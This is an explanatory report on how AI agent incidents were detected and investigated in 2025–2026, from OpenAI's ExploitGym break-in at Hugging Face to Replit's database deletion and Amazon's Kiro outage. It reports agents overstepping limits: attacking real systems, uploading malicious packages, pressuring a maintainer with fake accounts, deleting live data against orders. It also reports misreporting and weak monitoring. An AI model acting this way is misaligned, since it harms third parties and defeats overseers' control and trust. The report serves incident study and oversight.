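At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators think something outside the agents shut them down, but they don't know what. The transcripts don't show the cause, because each one ends when its agent stops. A record from whatever system starts and stops the agents might have shown it.

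OpenAI limited the investigation to events up to 13 July, although agents went on to compromise its own systems until 19 July. The agreed scope also excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards and response were. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published report and allowed only thirty direct extracts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say the removals left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

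Nobody could have read the material by hand in six days, so the investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The investigators found no sign that it lied to them, but they doubt that they would have noticed. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's description of a code change was deceptive. More time, or a model from another company, could have given some protection against this.

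### How long OpenAI took to notice

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in.

| Date | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool reported agents scanning the network; staff traced this to ExploitGym and found a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
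| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package service; staff found that agents had gained administrator access | OpenAI took the service offline, made fixes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity on OpenAI's systems | OpenAI began to stop the tests |
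| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence | They connected the two incidents |

OpenAI took nine days from the first intrusion on 11 July to find out that its agents were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had already shut them out. Fortune (2026) lists OpenAI's ignorance of the attack among the main points of its report. None of the agents alerted a person. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so, and none that tried.

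The two companies made the connection by matching identifiers. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package service and the same storage account.

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. The June warning is the clearest example, because staff had found the message board and linked it to the right test. Somebody with the authority to stop the test needed to understand what the board meant, and better logs wouldn't have helped much with that.

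### Anthropic's search of its old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that Anthropic had found three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, could have gained internet access. A much larger search brought the total to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

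In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. SecurityWeek reports that 15 third parties installed the package and that the model used it to get into a real security company's systems. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

The transcripts showed what the models had done, but on their own they could have misled an investigator about the test environment. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Only the actual network settings could show that the instructions in the transcript were wrong. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which also suggests a fault in the set-up and not only in the models.

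The configuration error explains how the models reached real targets but doesn't fully explain what they did there. Anthropic has asked METR to investigate, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

Anthropic already had the evidence when OpenAI made its announcement. What changed in July was that somebody had a reason to search for it.

### The false police tip

In October, Anthropic published a second set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covering four kinds of behaviour. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or payment, and worked around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved US federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the behaviour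 much less severe than in the cybersecurity incidents.

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form there, suggesting that it might have information about a killing.

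Anthropic could establish which model had sent the tip and what task it had been doing. The website's records showed that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded to the police. The police could therefore confirm that no detective had wasted time on it, which Anthropic couldn't have known from its own records.

The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The submission had been in the site's records all along, but nobody there had a reason to connect it with an AI company. If the submission had included an identifier for the agent and a contact at Anthropic, whoever ran the site could have asked about it in July, provided someone looked at a message already marked as spam.

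Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in its report to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. This pattern covers several cases but may not explain the tip, since the model's task was to make up something to do on the page and then do it. Outsiders can't check most of the other cases because Anthropic didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has stopped giving its internal evaluations live access to the web.

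### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. It reports that no harm resulted.

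The record of the run showed these actions, but not whether the model believed the maintainer was part of the exercise. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute tested this with replays in which it told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The rate of attacks didn't fall. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

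Given these results, a simple misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the models' behaviour. The results also show why an investigator shouldn't treat a model's opinion of an action as evidence of whether the model would take it. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the institute's results leave some doubt about how they would behave if they thought the situation was real.

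### METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring

This section covers only incidents that somebody found. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

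METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. These led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A count of four incidents in 481 million transcripts therefore depends on how well the search worked as well as on how the models behaved.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it then deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives.

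The agent admitted the deletion to Lemkin and said it had panicked. It also told him that the data couldn't be restored, but he tried Replit's restore function anyway, and it worked. The saved copies of the database were more reliable than the agent's account on whether the data could be recovered, which was what mattered most to him at that moment.

The conversation couldn't establish why the agent had deleted anything, since the claim of panic was only the agent's own explanation.

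Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded publicly after seeing Lemkin's posts, so the company appears to have learned of the problem from its customer. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This was a sensible fix whatever the agent's reason for the deletion, because Lemkin's order to stop making changes was only an instruction to the model, and nothing in the database enforced it.

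### Amazon and the Kiro agent

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon cloud service in December 2025. The newspaper's sources inside Amazon said engineers had let the agent make changes, and it had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

Amazon disputed this account and blamed user error, saying an engineer's access had been set up with broader permissions than expected. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change. It also pointed out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

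Both explanations can be true. The permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent chose to do it, if the newspaper's sources are right. An engineer with the same permissions might not have chosen to delete the environment, but narrower permissions would have stopped the deletion no matter who or what proposed it.

Amazon's internal records could probably settle most of this. The agent's log should show whether the model proposed the deletion or an engineer asked for it, and whether anyone approved it. The access system's records should show whose permissions it used. Amazon hasn't published either, so outsiders have only a company statement and anonymous sources. The interruption would have been obvious to Amazon at the time, but the public didn't hear about the agent's part in it until two months later.

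### The cases compared

The table applies the bank investigator's five questions to each case, with the record or other evidence that supplied the answer.

| Case | Which agent? | For whom? | With what permissions? | Doing what? | Why? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Mostly: transcripts matched to messages | Yes for the original tasks: prompts. Work assigned by other agents: messages | Partly: OpenAI's account of a shared credential | Mostly: transcripts, message board and Hugging Face's records | Partly: written reasoning |
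| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Yes: transcripts | Yes: test records | Yes: network settings, which contradicted the instructions | Yes: transcripts | Partly: configuration error; METR is investigating |
| False police tip | Yes: Anthropic's records | Yes: Anthropic's records | Partly: the task involved live websites | Yes: Anthropic's records and the website's | Partly: the task description |
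| UK AI Security Institute | Yes: test records | Yes: test records | Yes: test settings | Yes: test records | Partly: replays |
| Replit | Yes: conversation | Yes: conversation | Partly: the deletion showed that the agent had live access | Yes: conversation and restored database | No: only the agent's explanation |
| Amazon and Kiro | Yes: press report and Amazon's statement | Partly: an unnamed engineer | Partly: Amazon's statement, without logs | Partly: anonymous sources | Disputed |
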